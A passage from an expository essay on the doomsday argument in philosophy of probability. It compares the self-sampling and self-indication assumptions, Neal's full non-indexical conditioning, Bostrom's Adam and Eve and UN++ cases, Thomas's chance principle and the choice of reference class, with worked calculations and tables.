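This condition fails for the Berlin Wall, since Gott could have visited Berlin before 1961 or after 1989. It is easier to meet for humanity, because no human can live before the first human or after the last. The factor that favors long-lived walls therefore favors long-lived species only if a longer human history would have given each of us a better chance of existing, which is the idea behind SIA. Without SIA, the main fault in Gott's forecast for humanity is that its prior leaves out evidence, and Leslie's version corrects that.

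### Ignorance as a set of priors

Even someone who knew nothing about N, the total number of humans, might object to the 1/N prior. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, complains that "we shouldn't be able to learn something from nothing". He finds that dropping the assumption that humans are typical doesn't solve the problem, because people who expected to be in the first tenth of all humans would still get a limit on N, though a different one.

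He concludes that the mistake is to represent ignorance with a single prior. Instead, an ignorant person should hold a set of priors, update each by Bayes' theorem, and accept only the conclusions on which they all agree. His set contains priors proportional to 1/N^γ for every γ greater than 1. He claims that the 95 percent limit on N grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so the set gives no prediction.

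His formula does not support that claim. For a birth rank R, it gives

P(N > K × R) = 1/K^γ,

and the 95 percent limit is therefore 20^(1/γ) × R. As γ approaches 1, the limit approaches 20 × R, which is Gott's result. Every prior in the set agrees that N is probably below 2.34 trillion. Only priors that fall more slowly than 1/N give higher limits:

| Prior proportional to | 95% limit on total births | Time left at 130 million births a year |
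|---|---|---|
| 1/N² | 523 billion | 3,100 years |
| 1/N | 2.34 trillion | 17,100 years |
| 1/√N | 46.8 trillion | 359,000 years |

The general idea still holds despite this error. Benétreau-Dupin also holds that an ignorant person has no reason to exclude any prior that keeps falling towards zero. This wider set includes priors that are nearly flat up to some enormous total and then drop away. Since that total can be as large as one likes, no limit on N holds under every prior in the set.

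A drawback of this approach is that a person with such a set of priors can conclude almost nothing about N until much more evidence comes in. We already have some evidence about humanity, and Bostrom would use it to choose the prior. On either view, the 17,100-year estimate depends on one particular prior, which nobody is obliged to accept.

### Applying the rule to itself

In 1997, P. T. Landsberg and J. N. Dewynne applied Gott's rule to the doomsday argument itself. The argument is far younger than humanity, so under the rule it should have far less time left. An argument published in 1993 was 33 years old in 2026, which gave it a 6 percent chance of lasting another 500 years, compared with 99.75 percent for a species that is 200,000 years old. People who trust the rule should therefore expect humanity to outlast the argument and see it refuted. Bradley Monton and Sherrilyn Roush went further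 in 2001 and argued that Gott's argument inevitably refutes itself.

The contrast is much smaller when humanity's duration is measured in births instead of years. Another 500 years at the present birth rate would add 65 billion births, and the chance that humanity ends before reaching that total is 36 percent.

A defender can also deny that arguments have the kind of lifetime Gott's rule applies to, since a proof is either valid or invalid from the start. Landsberg and Dewynne replied that the doomsday argument is a theory in physics, and that experience shows such theories are eventually refuted and revised. But that reply relies on the track record of physical theories, which is the sort of outside evidence Gott's rule leaves out. If such evidence is allowed for theories, it should be allowed for species too.

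## Does our existence cancel the argument?

The doomsday argument uses a person's birth rank as evidence, but not the fact that the person exists. If more people will ever live, there are more people one could have been, so existing may be evidence of a long human history. This is the self-indication assumption (SIA) applied to humanity, and it exactly offsets the evidence from birth rank.

The philosopher Dennis Dieks made this reply in 1992, although the astronomer Milan Ćirković notes in *Is Many Likelier Than Few* that Dieks has strong reservations about SIA itself. In 1994 Tomas Kopf, Pavel Krtous and Don Page showed that the two effects cancel exactly. Bartha and Hitchcock reached the same result, apparently independently, in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (1999). The physicist Ken Olum defended SIA against its critics in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*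 (2000).

### Multiplying by N and dividing by N

In the earlier case with two possible totals, the ordinary evidence gives a 5 percent chance of 200 billion humans and a 95 percent chance of 200 trillion.

1. SIA multiplies each probability by the number of people. That gives 0.05 × 200 billion = 10 billion for the smaller total and 0.95 × 200 trillion = 190 trillion for the larger, which is now 19,000 times as probable.
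2. A birth rank of 117 billion has a likelihood of 1/N, so learning it divides each figure by the number of people. The results are 10 billion / 200 billion = 0.05 and 190 trillion / 200 trillion = 0.95.

| | 200 billion | 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | 5% | 95% |
| After applying SIA | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| After learning one's birth rank | 5% | 95% |

Without the first step, the smaller total would have ended up at 98 percent. In general, for any total N at least as large as one's birth rank R,

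P(N | R) ∝ P(N) × N × 1/N = P(N).

Birth rank still rules out totals smaller than the number of people already born, but it does nothing else.

Nobody has ever held the probabilities in the middle row, because people already know their rough birth rank. Bartha and Hitchcock treat this as a case of "old evidence", the puzzle of how something a person has always known can support a hypothesis. They ask how learning the evidence would have changed the beliefs of someone who did not yet have it.

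The cancellation means the forecast depends only on the ordinary evidence, so it is not a reason for optimism. Olum thinks this evidence points to two main possibilities. Humanity may die out or lose its technology fairly soon, but if it doesn't, it will probably colonize the galaxy and last a very long time. He adds that the dangers are serious even if they are no larger than they first appear.

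### Random and guaranteed selection

Whether our existence is evidence of a large population depends on what coming into existence is like. Olum compares two experiments, each with a large pool of volunteers waiting in separate rooms. In both, the experimenter tosses a fair coin and puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails.

In the first experiment, the experimenter picks everyone at random. A volunteer who is picked should be 99 percent confident of tails, because he was a hundred times as likely to be picked if the coin landed tails. If he then learns that his room is one of the first ten, his confidence in tails should return to 1/2. In the second experiment, the experimenter has promised one particular volunteer a place. Being picked is no evidence about the coin for him, so he starts at 1/2, and he should become 99 percent confident of heads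 if he learns that he is in one of the first ten rooms.

The doomsday argument is sound if existing is like the second experiment. Olum thinks it is like the first, because everyone the experimenter picks at random can reason in the same way. In the second experiment, almost no one except the volunteer who was given the promise can use that volunteer's reasoning. Olum argues that to apply it to yourself, you would have to believe that you were bound to exist however history went, while most other people were not.

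Leslie objected that this treats people as if they had once been disembodied souls hoping for a body. A defender of SSA has to claim only that there was never a pool from which people might have gone unpicked, not that anyone's existence was guaranteed.

The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives an example that doesn't involve souls or volunteers. A sailor has a partner in each of two ports and tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he has a child with each woman. If it lands heads, he has one child, with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has never read. Suppose you are his child and know all this, but not which city comes first.

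Your mother was certain to have a child on tails and had an even chance on heads, so she should give tails a probability of 2/3. Neal thinks you should agree, since you know everything she knows. If you then find your city listed first in the guidebook, you learn that she would have had a child either way, and the probability returns to 1/2. The effects of your existence and your place in the order cancel, as they do in the calculation for humanity.

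The case is persuasive largely because the mother exists whichever way the coin lands, which makes the birth of a child ordinary evidence for her. Human history has no equivalent of the mother, so someone who rejects SIA can accept Neal's answer here without accepting it for humanity.

Olum also objects that SSA alone produces a sudden jump. Suppose tails creates ten billion people and heads creates a smaller number that you know. As that number falls to zero, SIA reduces the probability of heads smoothly to zero. SSA keeps it at 1/2 as long as heads creates at least one person, then drops it to zero when heads creates nobody. Bostrom's reasoning about the Incubator explains the jump, since your existence conflicts with heads only if heads creates nobody, but it doesn't make the jump look less odd.

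### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment about cosmology. In 2100, physicists have two theories left, both about equally plausible. On T1 the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and on T2 it contains a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes T2 a trillion times as probable as T1. *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković's reply to Olum, calls this close to a *reductio ad absurdum* of SIA.

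Nothing cancels SIA here, because nobody knows their birth rank among all the observers in the universe, and knowing their rank among humans is not enough. Bostrom takes this as a reason to reject SIA, since people can apply SIA where the doomsday argument has no force.

The philosopher Bradley Monton replied that the doomsday argument doesn't need a birth rank either. *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank* (Bradley 2005) argues that Monton's attempt fails, but an example of Neal's supports Monton's general idea. Someone who knew no archaeology might still know that they were one of roughly a billion people born between the invention of nuclear weapons and the first Moon landing. Under SSA, the probability of belonging to that group is a billion divided by N, so larger totals again become less probable in proportion to their size.

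Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories start out equally likely. If everyone accepted a single theory in which small and large universes both exist, and the large ones have a trillion times as many observers, they would all expect to be in a large one. He sees no reason to treat possible observers differently from actual ones.

But Olum also suggests that the theories may not start out equally probable. Suppose a stranger offers you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today. If you refuse, you presumably think there is less than a 10 percent chance that he will pay. If you would also refuse when he offers ten million dollars, you must think the chance is below one in ten million. For you to keep refusing, the probability has to fall at least as fast as the promised reward rises. Olum says the probability of a cosmological theory should perhaps fall in the same way,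 in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. T1 and T2 would then be equally probable after we apply SIA.

He also wants such a rule to guard against crank theories. A crank might claim that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies on "other planes". The chance that every reputable scientist is wrong about this is surely greater than one in 10^(10^100), so without some penalty for size, SIA would make the claim nearly certain.

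### The reply to Olum

Bostrom and Ćirković find no justification for penalizing theories that posit large universes. They argue that scientists prefer theories with few independent assumptions, not theories with little matter, and that cosmologists are not reluctant to propose enormous universes. The thought experiment also stipulates that the physicists have good theoretical reasons for giving T1 and T2 similar probabilities.

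They then change the example so that the penalty doesn't help. The universe is the same size under two new theories, T3 and T4, but has a trillion times as many observers under T4. The philosopher accepts a bet that pays him $1,000 if the experiment favours T4 and costs him $10,000 if it favours T3. The experiment favours T3, so he loses. But it had a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result, so his odds against T3 fall only from a trillion to one to a million to one, and he takes the same bet again.

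Olum could respond by penalizing theories for their number of observers instead of their size, but this would cancel SIA completely. The calculation for humanity would become P(N) × 1/N × N × 1/N, which is P(N)/N, and the doomsday argument would return.

The philosopher looks foolish partly because he loses in the story. If a coin flip had decided whether T3 or T4 was true in each of many universes, nearly all the philosophers offered the bet would live in T4 universes and win. With only one universe, there is no such majority, and this is the case where SSA and SIA disagree.

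The two sides also differ about quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, short and long histories both exist, so the doomsday argument doesn't apply. Olum finds it strange that the risk of a disaster should depend on how one interprets the physics. Bostrom and Ćirković welcome the connection because it might help test the interpretations. Suppose early quantum events had a 10^-30 chance of producing a world with 10^50 observers, and otherwise produced one with 10^10. Finding ourselves in the crowded world would be astonishing if only one history is real, but expected if both are, because nearly all observers would live there.

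In a separate paper, Ćirković rejects the comparison with the stranger. He says he would happily risk a dollar on the offer of ten million if the stranger gave no other sign of dishonesty, because the size of the reward matters as well as the odds. He prefers the example of a slot machine whose workings nobody knows, and argues that people should be more willing to put a dollar into a machine with an advertised prize of a million dollars than into one with a prize of ten dollars.

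He also argues that SIA favours absurdly crowded worlds. If SIA gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers, it should favour 10^99 observers in each planetary system over 10^9, although there is not enough energy to support that many. This objection is weaker, because SIA favours more observers only when other things are equal, and physics already rules out 10^99 per system.

### Observers who would exist either way

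Leslie tested SIA on a real theory. In 1983 L. S. Marochnik proposed that planets form only around stars at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy, where the stars orbit at the same rate as the spiral arms. Suppose that 1 percent of stars are in this zone, and that a rival theory says planets form everywhere. Suppose also that the two theories are equally likely before we take our own existence into account, and that astronomers then discover that the Sun is in the zone. Under SSA, the discovery makes Marochnik's theory 100 times as likely as its rival. Under SIA, the rival starts out 100 times as likely because it implies more observers, so the discovery only makes the two theories equally likely.

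Leslie takes this as evidence against SIA, since a theory whose risky prediction proves correct should be favored. Olum accepts the result, though he admits it is counterintuitive. Ćirković replies that lowering the theory's probability in advance because it predicts few observers assumes SIA.

To settle the matter, Neal imagines intelligent beings made of plasma who live in the atmosphere of every star, whichever theory is true. When the beings in the Sun notice humans on Earth, they should count this as evidence against Marochnik's theory, under which only 1 percent of stars have planets. When they learn that the Sun is in the zone, the odds return to even, so ordinary reasoning leads them to the same answer as SIA. Neal compares the discovery of humans in the zone to finding a fish in an acidic lake, which is no evidence that the fish lives *only* in acidic lakes.

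This doesn't refute SSA. If humans and star-beings both belong to the reference class, SSA without SIA also leads them to agree. But their answer depends on how many star-beings there are. If there are only a few per star, both groups favor Marochnik's theory 100 to 1, and if there are trillions, both give even odds. Neal objects that the number of star-beings should have no bearing on where planets form.

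The same test supports the philosopher in the T3 and T4 case. A star-being would be a trillion times as likely to find an inhabited planet around its own star on T4, and so would agree with him. The test doesn't support him in the original case, because a larger universe does not make any particular star more likely to have inhabited planets. SIA is therefore easier to defend in the T3 and T4 case, which Bostrom and Ćirković devised to defeat Olum's penalty, than in the original.

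### Full non-indexical conditioning

Neal wants to replace both SSA and SIA with a single rule, which he calls full non-indexical conditioning (FNC). Under FNC, you take everything you remember, however trivial, and work out how probable each hypothesis makes it that someone with exactly those memories exists. You leave out the further fact that this someone is you. Because FNC doesn't treat anyone as a random draw, it needs no reference class.

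Including your trivial memories in the evidence changes the result. Suppose an experimenter recruits between 1 and 20 people, with each number equally likely, and every recruit tosses a coin three times. You get heads, tails, tails. Given only that somebody got this sequence, 20 recruits would be about seven times as probable as one. But several people in a large group might get the same three tosses. Practically nobody else could share all your memories, so if each recruit has a tiny probability ε of having them, the probability that one of n recruits does is very nearly nε. Twenty recruits are therefore 20 times as probable as one, as SIA also implies.

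Your memories include what you know about your birth rank. Under FNC, you update only on the fact that there is a person with a rank of about 117 billion and all your other memories. People born later don't affect whether that person exists, so the likelihood is the same tiny number whether humanity's total is 200 billion or 200 trillion. The likelihood therefore has no 1/N factor, and the probabilities stay at 5 and 95 percent.

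Full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) leaves out self-locating evidence, which is information about who, where or when one is. This seems to conflict with Neal's principle that people should use all their evidence. Full indexical conditioning, which includes such evidence, restores the 1/N factor. Neal replies that a full set of memories normally identifies one person anyway.

FNC also agrees with the Presumptuous Philosopher, as the table shows. The last two rows combine SIA with the penalties that Olum's critics considered.

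| | Probability of 200 billion humans | T2 against T1 (larger universe) | T4 against T3 (denser universe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA without SIA | 98% | Even | Even |
| SSA with SIA | 5% | A trillion to 1 | A trillion to 1 |
| FNC | 5% | A trillion to 1 | A trillion to 1 |
| SIA, with a penalty for size | 5% | Even | A trillion to 1 |
| SIA, with a penalty for observers | 98% | Even | Even |

Neal admits some discomfort about this. He imagines calculating that the galaxy has a thousand planets like Earth, then repeating the work with a better theory of gravity and getting a billion. Allowing for possible mistakes, he considers the two answers equally likely. FNC makes the second answer a million times as probable as the first before he has checked the arithmetic. He thinks the effect would be smaller in practice, because if civilizations were very common, one would probably have interfered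 with Earth or made itself known.

He draws no firm conclusion about theories that differ only in the size of the universe. He doubts that anyone has a sound basis for the prior. Natural selection may have given people reasonable expectations about fish and ocean currents, but it is unlikely to have done so for the shape of the universe.

### Knowing one's rank from the end

Neal believes there are good reasons to reject the doomsday argument even without knowing where it goes wrong. One is a thought experiment that reverses the usual case. Suppose astronomers detect an asteroid that will certainly kill everyone, and you are alone on South Georgia, a remote island on the opposite side of the Earth from the impact. The shock wave will reach you last, so you know you will be the last human to die, but you don't know for certain how many people came before you.

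By the logic of the doomsday argument, being last is more likely if fewer people have ever lived. The odds that history is a hoax and only 117,000 people have ever lived, against the accepted figure of 117 billion, would therefore rise by a factor of a million. Neal thinks it absurd to start doubting population statistics and archaeology for this reason.

A defender can reply, as Bostrom does to the baby paradox, that the prior matters. The evidence for human history is so strong that a hoax on this scale might remain incredible even after a millionfold increase. The shift between estimates that people take seriously is small, since being last would favour a total of 93 billion over 117 billion by a factor of 1.26. The reversed case is less absurd than it first appears, but the defender must still accept that the date of one's death is evidence about the size of ancient populations. SIA and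 FNC both remove this effect.

Neal gives a spatial example of the same pattern. Villagers in the Himalayas know that their settlement of about 100 people is the highest in the world, and they think the world's population is equally likely to be a few million or a few billion. Under SSA, they should favour the few million by a factor of a thousand.

Rejecting SIA can also lead to presumptuous conclusions. Earth has about 10^21 times as many bacteria as humans. If bacteria were intelligent, SSA would make it extremely unlikely that you would be human, so SSA reduces the odds of the theory that bacteria are intelligent by a factor of 10^21. There are good reasons to doubt that theory, but this isn't one of them. Under FNC, being human is no evidence either way, because intelligent bacteria would not affect the chance that someone with your memories exists. SIA gives the same answer because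 it raises the odds by a factor of 10^21 and then lowers them by the same factor.

### Infinite universes

Bostrom also objected, in a 1998 email, *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, that SIA makes it certain in advance that the universe is infinite, if an infinite universe is possible at all. More exactly, as the economist Robin Hanson pointed out to him, the hypothesis must start with a probability above zero. However small that probability is, SIA raises it to 1, because an infinite universe would have infinitely many observers. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* raises the same problem.

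The conclusion that the world is infinite may well be true. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, says that the most favoured cosmological theories describe such a world. The objection to SIA is that it would have made a philosopher just as certain of this before anyone had built a telescope, and that no later measurement could have lowered that certainty.

FNC has a milder version of the problem. It stops favoring larger universes once a universe is large enough that someone almost certainly has your memories. But Neal estimates that a human brain could hold at least 10 to the power of 30 billion different sets of memories, while the observable universe might contain 10^42 observers over its whole history. There is a limit to how strongly FNC favors a vast universe over one the size of the observable universe, but the effect is still far too strong for any ordinary evidence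 to reverse.

SSA also runs into trouble if the universe is infinite, although it doesn't imply that it is. SSA relies on the fraction of observers who have some property, and that fraction may not be well defined when there are infinitely many observers. Ćirković argues that a finite birth rank in an infinite population cannot support any shift in probability, so the doomsday argument loses its force along with SIA. If every theory has infinitely many observers, SIA doesn't favour any of them over the others.

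FNC fails here too. In an infinite universe, someone with your memories probably exists whatever else is true, and so does someone who misremembers the result of every experiment. Neal recommends ignoring infinity for now, arguing that the difference between an unimaginably large universe and an infinite one is unlikely to matter for questions about our own surroundings. Ćirković suggests comparing the density of observers instead of their total number. This would remove the automatic preference for an infinite universe but not the preference for a crowded one.

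The cancellation is also less secure if humanity might have an infinite future, because it would then mean multiplying by infinity and dividing by it. Bartha and Hitchcock suggest that the more complex cases may need a non-standard form of probability theory. FNC avoids this difficulty if the rest of the universe is not too large, because the chance that someone with your memories was about the 117 billionth person born is the same whether later births eventually stop or go on forever.

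## Bostrom's Adam and Eve cases against the sampling rule

Bostrom rejects SIA, but SSA without it also has strange consequences. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), he tested SSA by imagining the first two humans applying doomsday reasoning to themselves. The reference class in these cases includes every human who will ever live, and there are no other observers.

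### The serpent's advice

Adam and Eve know that they are the first two people, and that if Eve becomes pregnant, they will have to leave Eden and will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry. If Eve conceives, it argues, they will turn out to have been the first two of billions of people, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. If she doesn't, nobody else will ever live, and their being the first two is unsurprising.

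Suppose that the chance of pregnancy is 1/2 and that it would lead to a total of 2 billion people. Under SSA, the likelihood of being one of the first two is 1 without a pregnancy and one in a billion with one. The probability of pregnancy is therefore

(1/2 × 1/1,000,000,000) / (1/2 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 1/2 × 1) ≈ one in a billion.

Learning more about conception wouldn't help Eve, because even a huge pool of statistics from beings who don't count as observers would only confirm the prior of 1/2.

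### Lazy Adam

Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve resolve to have a child, by a method that cannot fail, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The chance of such a deer is one in ten thousand. With the same 2 billion people at stake, the probability becomes

(1/10,000 × 1) / (1/10,000 × 1 + 9,999/10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000) ≈ 99.999 percent.

Adam should expect a deer on the mornings when he makes this resolution and not on the others, so he seems able to control the future by willpower, whereas Eve seemed able only to foresee it. To expect a deer on each of ten mornings, he would have to plan for about 10^40 descendants, because the chance of such a run is one in 10^40.

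In another version, Adam shuffles a deck of cards, and later that morning Eve decides she wants the queen of spades on top. They resolve to have a child unless that card is on top. Eve can then be almost certain of finding it there, so she seems to have changed the past, because the card was in place before she thought of it.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* describes a machine that will give humanity an unimaginably large future population unless the next 100 hands in a poker game are all royal flushes. In five-card poker, the chance of that is about one in 10^581. But under SSA, people should expect the royal flushes if the population at stake is large enough.

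### Expecting a deer without causing one

Bostrom argues that SSA gives Adam a reason to expect a deer but doesn't give him psychic powers. His expectation can be reasonable and still be wrong. Someone outside the reference class who knew the same facts about the world would put the chance of a deer at one in ten thousand, whatever Adam had resolved.

Bostrom considers what would have happened if Adam had tried his scheme, using a simplified version of the philosopher David Lewis's theory of such "what if" statements, called counterfactuals. We imagine a world where Adam makes his resolution, but which otherwise matches the real one as closely as possible in its laws and its history up to that moment. The deer would start out where they really were, and no law of nature would connect them to Adam's intentions, so almost certainly none would have come.

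We can be confident of this because we know that many people were born after Adam. He doesn't know that, and if he did, he could infer that his scheme would fail. For him, the resolution is a sign that a deer will come but doesn't make it come, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain but doesn't cause it.

This explains away the psychic powers, but Adam is still almost certain that a deer will come. Bostrom defends this belief by arguing that a sound method can mislead people in exceptional positions, which is also how he defends the doomsday argument against the objection about early humans. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* rejects that defence. If a theory implied that anyone who felt lucky should be 90 percent confident that a coin would land heads, the theory would be wrong however the coin landed. Similarly, the objection to Adam's belief is that he shouldn't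 have expected a deer. Bostrom's defence doesn't answer this, because it shows only that someone can reason well and still be wrong.

### UN++

People might one day be able to try a scheme like Adam and Eve's. In Bostrom's example, an all-powerful and extremely stable world government called UN++ learns in 2100 that a series of gamma-ray bursts threatens human settlements. Each burst has a 90 percent chance of happening. The government resolves that for every burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by a large factor.

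If that factor is 1,000, the probability of any one burst falls from 90 percent to

(0.9 × 1/1,000) / (0.9 × 1/1,000 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.9 percent.

If the list contains ten independent bursts, the chance that none will happen is one in ten billion by the astronomers' figures, but about 91 percent under SSA. Under SSA, then, a population policy would seem to protect humanity from the bursts.

Since humans could conceivably set up such a government, a critic might say that SSA implies we already have the power to stop gamma-ray bursts. Bostrom replies that carrying out the plan would give us evidence that the bursts won't happen, but wouldn't prevent them. As long as nobody carries it out, we can say that doing so would have made no difference.

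He adds that under SSA, we should think it extremely unlikely that anyone will carry out the plan. If someone did, either the bursts would not happen, despite enormous odds that they would, or people alive today would be among the very first of an astronomical number of humans.

Whether the government should adopt the plan depends on one's theory of rational choice. If what a choice is evidence for matters, the government should adopt the plan, provided the bursts are harmful enough. If only the effects of a choice matter, it shouldn't, unless a long run of coincidences would itself count as causation. Bostrom finds that in that case the government should choose whatever it initially guesses it will choose.

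In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom admits that if we knew for certain that UN++ existed and would keep to its plan, SSA would require us to expect the bursts not to happen. He calls the consequences that he can't explain away "sufficiently repugnant" to justify going beyond SSA, but he has no further argument against someone who is willing to accept them.

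### The same calculation as the doomsday argument

These cases are all the doomsday argument with different numbers. Suppose one outcome, with probability p, keeps the total population small, and the other makes it k times as large. Under SSA, learning that you are early enough to exist in either case raises the probability of the small population from p to p / (p + (1 − p)/k).

| | What keeps the population small | Probability before | Population otherwise | Probability under SSA |
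|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument | Humanity ends at 200 billion births | 5% | 1,000 times as large | 98% |
| Serpent's advice | No pregnancy | 50% | A billion times as large | 99.9999999% |
| Lazy Adam | A wounded deer | 0.01% | A billion times as large | 99.999% |
| UN++, one burst | No burst | 10% | 1,000 times as large | 99.1% |

Anyone who relies on the doomsday argument therefore has to accept the other results, find a relevant difference between the cases, or change the sampling rule. Adding SIA would cancel the shift in every row, while Bostrom instead proposes a narrower reference class.

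Leslie thought Eve should still worry about pregnancy, because SSA works smoothly only if the relevant part of the future is already "as good as determined". Bostrom doesn't think determinism matters, and says we can ask what Eve should believe if she knew her world was deterministic. Leslie's reply also doesn't apply to the card trick, where the top card is already in place.

Schwarz gives a modern case that doesn't involve chance. Suppose we have built a device that will destroy all humans if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and will ensure our survival for millions of years if it is odd. Nobody has been able to measure the digit. Doomsday reasoning implies that the digit is almost certainly even, because our birth rank is early.

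Ćirković suggested that the cases are less troubling because nobody could be in Adam's position. Adam would have to be practically certain that a child would lead to billions of descendants, and even a message from God might be a dream. Ćirković later compared Adam to a time traveller who tries to kill his grandfather. The traveller should expect something to stop him, and Adam should likewise expect not to have many descendants, even if no deer comes.

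Bostrom replies that more realistic numbers would make the shift smaller but not remove it. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* gives an example with modest odds. Humanity faces few other threats, but a bomb will destroy the world if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47. If survival would make the total population 1,000 times as large, SSA raises the probability of a 47 from 2 percent to 95 percent. This is a good reply to Ćirković because it doesn't require anyone to be certain of anything extraordinary.

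Adam's case may also differ from humanity's because Adam knows how likely a deer is to appear, while nobody knows how likely humanity is to end early. Northcott's *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument* presents a further case in which the argument either requires a belief in miracles or is irrelevant. Northcott finds that the argument's chances of avoiding this dilemma depend partly on how uncertain the ordinary probability estimates are.

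### Quantum Joe and known chances

Bostrom's last case is about known chances. Joe, an amateur scientist, has discovered that he is the only observer in the universe so far. He builds a quantum device that produces a digit from 0 to 9, each with a chance of 1/10. If the digit is zero, Joe will be the only observer who ever exists. Any other digit sets off a machine that makes 10,000 clones of him. Bostrom stipulates that the many-worlds interpretation is false, so only one of these outcomes happens. Under SSA, the probability of a zero is

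(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/10,001) ≈ 99.9 percent.

This seems to violate Lewis's Principal Principle, the rule that someone who knows the chance of an event should normally assign it that probability. The rule has an exception for "inadmissible" evidence. For example, someone who has seen a coin land tails should no longer give heads a probability of 1/2.

Bostrom argues that Joe's knowledge of his own position is inadmissible too. Chances describe objective patterns in the world, so they don't reflect self-locating evidence. Joe can therefore accept that the chance of a zero is 10 percent and still be 99.9 percent confident of getting a zero.

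In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, Thomas (2021) develops a version of the Principal Principle that leads to the opposite answer. He thinks the principle should apply directly to people who know who and where they are, since people who rely on chances usually do. A version that applied only to people with no idea of their own position would be nearly useless.

Thomas also has to deal with the way people describe events. Suppose that Suzy is about to toss a fair coin and gives the name "Topper" to whichever side will land face up. She is certain that Topper will come up, but Topper is either heads or tails, and each of those has a chance of only 1/2. He avoids this problem by requiring descriptions of the situation and the outcome that don't use such names or words like "I" and "now". His rule is

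credence in H, given E and "I am G" = chance of H, given E.

Credence means degree of confidence, H is the outcome, and E describes the situation. "I am G" specifies who one is and at what time, and G must fit exactly one person at one time in every possible world where E is true. Joe meets this condition because exactly one first observer is about to switch on the device, whatever digit comes up. Under Thomas's rule, Joe should be 10 percent confident of a zero. Eve should likewise put the risk of pregnancy at 1/2, and Adam should go hunting.

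### What Thomas's rule implies for humanity

Thomas applies the rule to a case where humanity has a 1/2 chance of ending after 100 billion births and a 1/2 chance of ending after 100 quadrillion. Someone learns that they were the 70 billionth person born. Under SSA, learning this makes the smaller total a million times as probable as the larger. On Thomas's rule, the person should give each total a probability of 1/2 after learning their rank, so before learning it they should have considered the larger total a million times as probable as the smaller.

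Thomas agrees that this earlier confidence looks ridiculous. But the person who has it knows the chances and has essentially no idea of their own place in the world, and Thomas doesn't think surprising results about such a person should worry us much. His probabilities are the same as those SIA gives, but he gets them from the link between belief and chance, so he doesn't have to treat existence as evidence or choose a reference class.

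The rule also gives an answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and researchers toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, erase her memory of that day and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

She could be in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that it was Monday, she would know her position whichever way the coin landed, and Thomas's rule would make heads and tails equally probable. The same would be true if she learned only that it was either heads and Monday or tails and Tuesday. All three situations must therefore be equally probable, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

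Dieks (2007) had already connected the two problems. He argued that our beliefs should change drastically if we forget the date and change back when we learn it again, and that this doesn't require SIA. In his view, people who answer 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty should think the doomsday argument fails, while people who answer 1/2 should agree that doom is imminent.

Everyday experience with chance can't settle the disagreement between Thomas and Bostrom, because their views give different probabilities only when the outcome affects the number of observers. An ordinary coin toss has no effect on how many people will ever live, so SSA also gives heads a probability of 1/2. Thomas's account is more uniform, because Bostrom has to treat Joe's knowledge of his position as a special exception.

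Thomas is least satisfied with how his own view handles duplicates. Suppose that the 100 quadrillion people in the long history are a million distant copies of the 100 billion in the short one. Nobody's evidence would then single out one position in the long history. In such cases, his theory weights each outcome by the number of positions that fit the evidence. It therefore implies that everyone should be extremely confident of the long history, which Thomas accepts.

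The same thing could happen to Joe. If each clone woke up believing he was the original Joe, about to switch on the device, Joe couldn't rule out being a clone. The probability of a zero would fall to about one in 90,000, whereas under SSA without SIA it would go back to 10 percent.

Thomas's main argument requires known chances, which nobody has for human extinction. But he thinks something similar applies to other probability judgments, because people usually take their own position for granted when they make them. If the 5 percent prior in Bostrom's doomsday example is the estimate of someone who has no idea when they live, SSA does raise it to 98 percent. But people who study nuclear war or asteroids know which century they are in. If the 5 percent is their estimate and already takes that knowledge into account, adjusting it for birth rank would count the same evidence twice.

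## Who counts as one of us: choosing the reference class

Under SSA, the doomsday argument treats each person as a random member of a reference class. So far that class has been all humans who will ever live, but it could be wider or narrower. Everyone alive today belongs to many groups, and the same calculation gives a different estimate of each group's future.

### One person, three classes

A woman who has just learned of the doomsday argument belongs to the species *Homo sapiens*. She also belongs to the genus *Homo*, which includes extinct relatives such as the Neanderthals, and to the group of people who have learned of the argument since Carter proposed it in 1983.

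Someone alive today has a birth rank of about 117 billion among *Homo sapiens*. Nobody has a reliable count of births in the rest of the genus, but if the other species averaged 20,000 births a year for 2.5 million years, they would add 50 billion. Suppose also that a million people have learned of the argument so far, and that another 50,000 do so each year. With a 1/N prior, each class has an even chance of ending before it doubles in size and a 95 percent chance of ending before it reaches 20 times its present size.

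| Class | Members so far | New members a year | Even chance of ending within | 95% chance of ending within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 117 billion | 130 million | 900 years | 17,100 years |
| Genus *Homo* | 167 billion | 130 million | 1,300 years | 24,400 years |
| People who know the argument | 1 million | 50,000 | 20 years | 380 years |

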